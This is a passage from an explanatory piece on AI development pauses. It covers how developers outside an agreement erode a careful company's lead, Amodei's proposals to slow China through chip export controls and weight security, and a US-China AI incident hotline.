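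The hardest problem is developers and countries that never join. If a careful company is six months ahead of a developer outside the agreement, a 90-day hold uses up half of its lead. Amodei proposes slowing China down as well by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres, and protecting model weights from theft. If this works, American companies can pause for longer without losing their lead. He also welcomes the new hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. But China has less reason to accept limits from a country that is trying to keep it behind, and without its agreement the length of any pause will depend partly on how quickly Chinese developers catch up.
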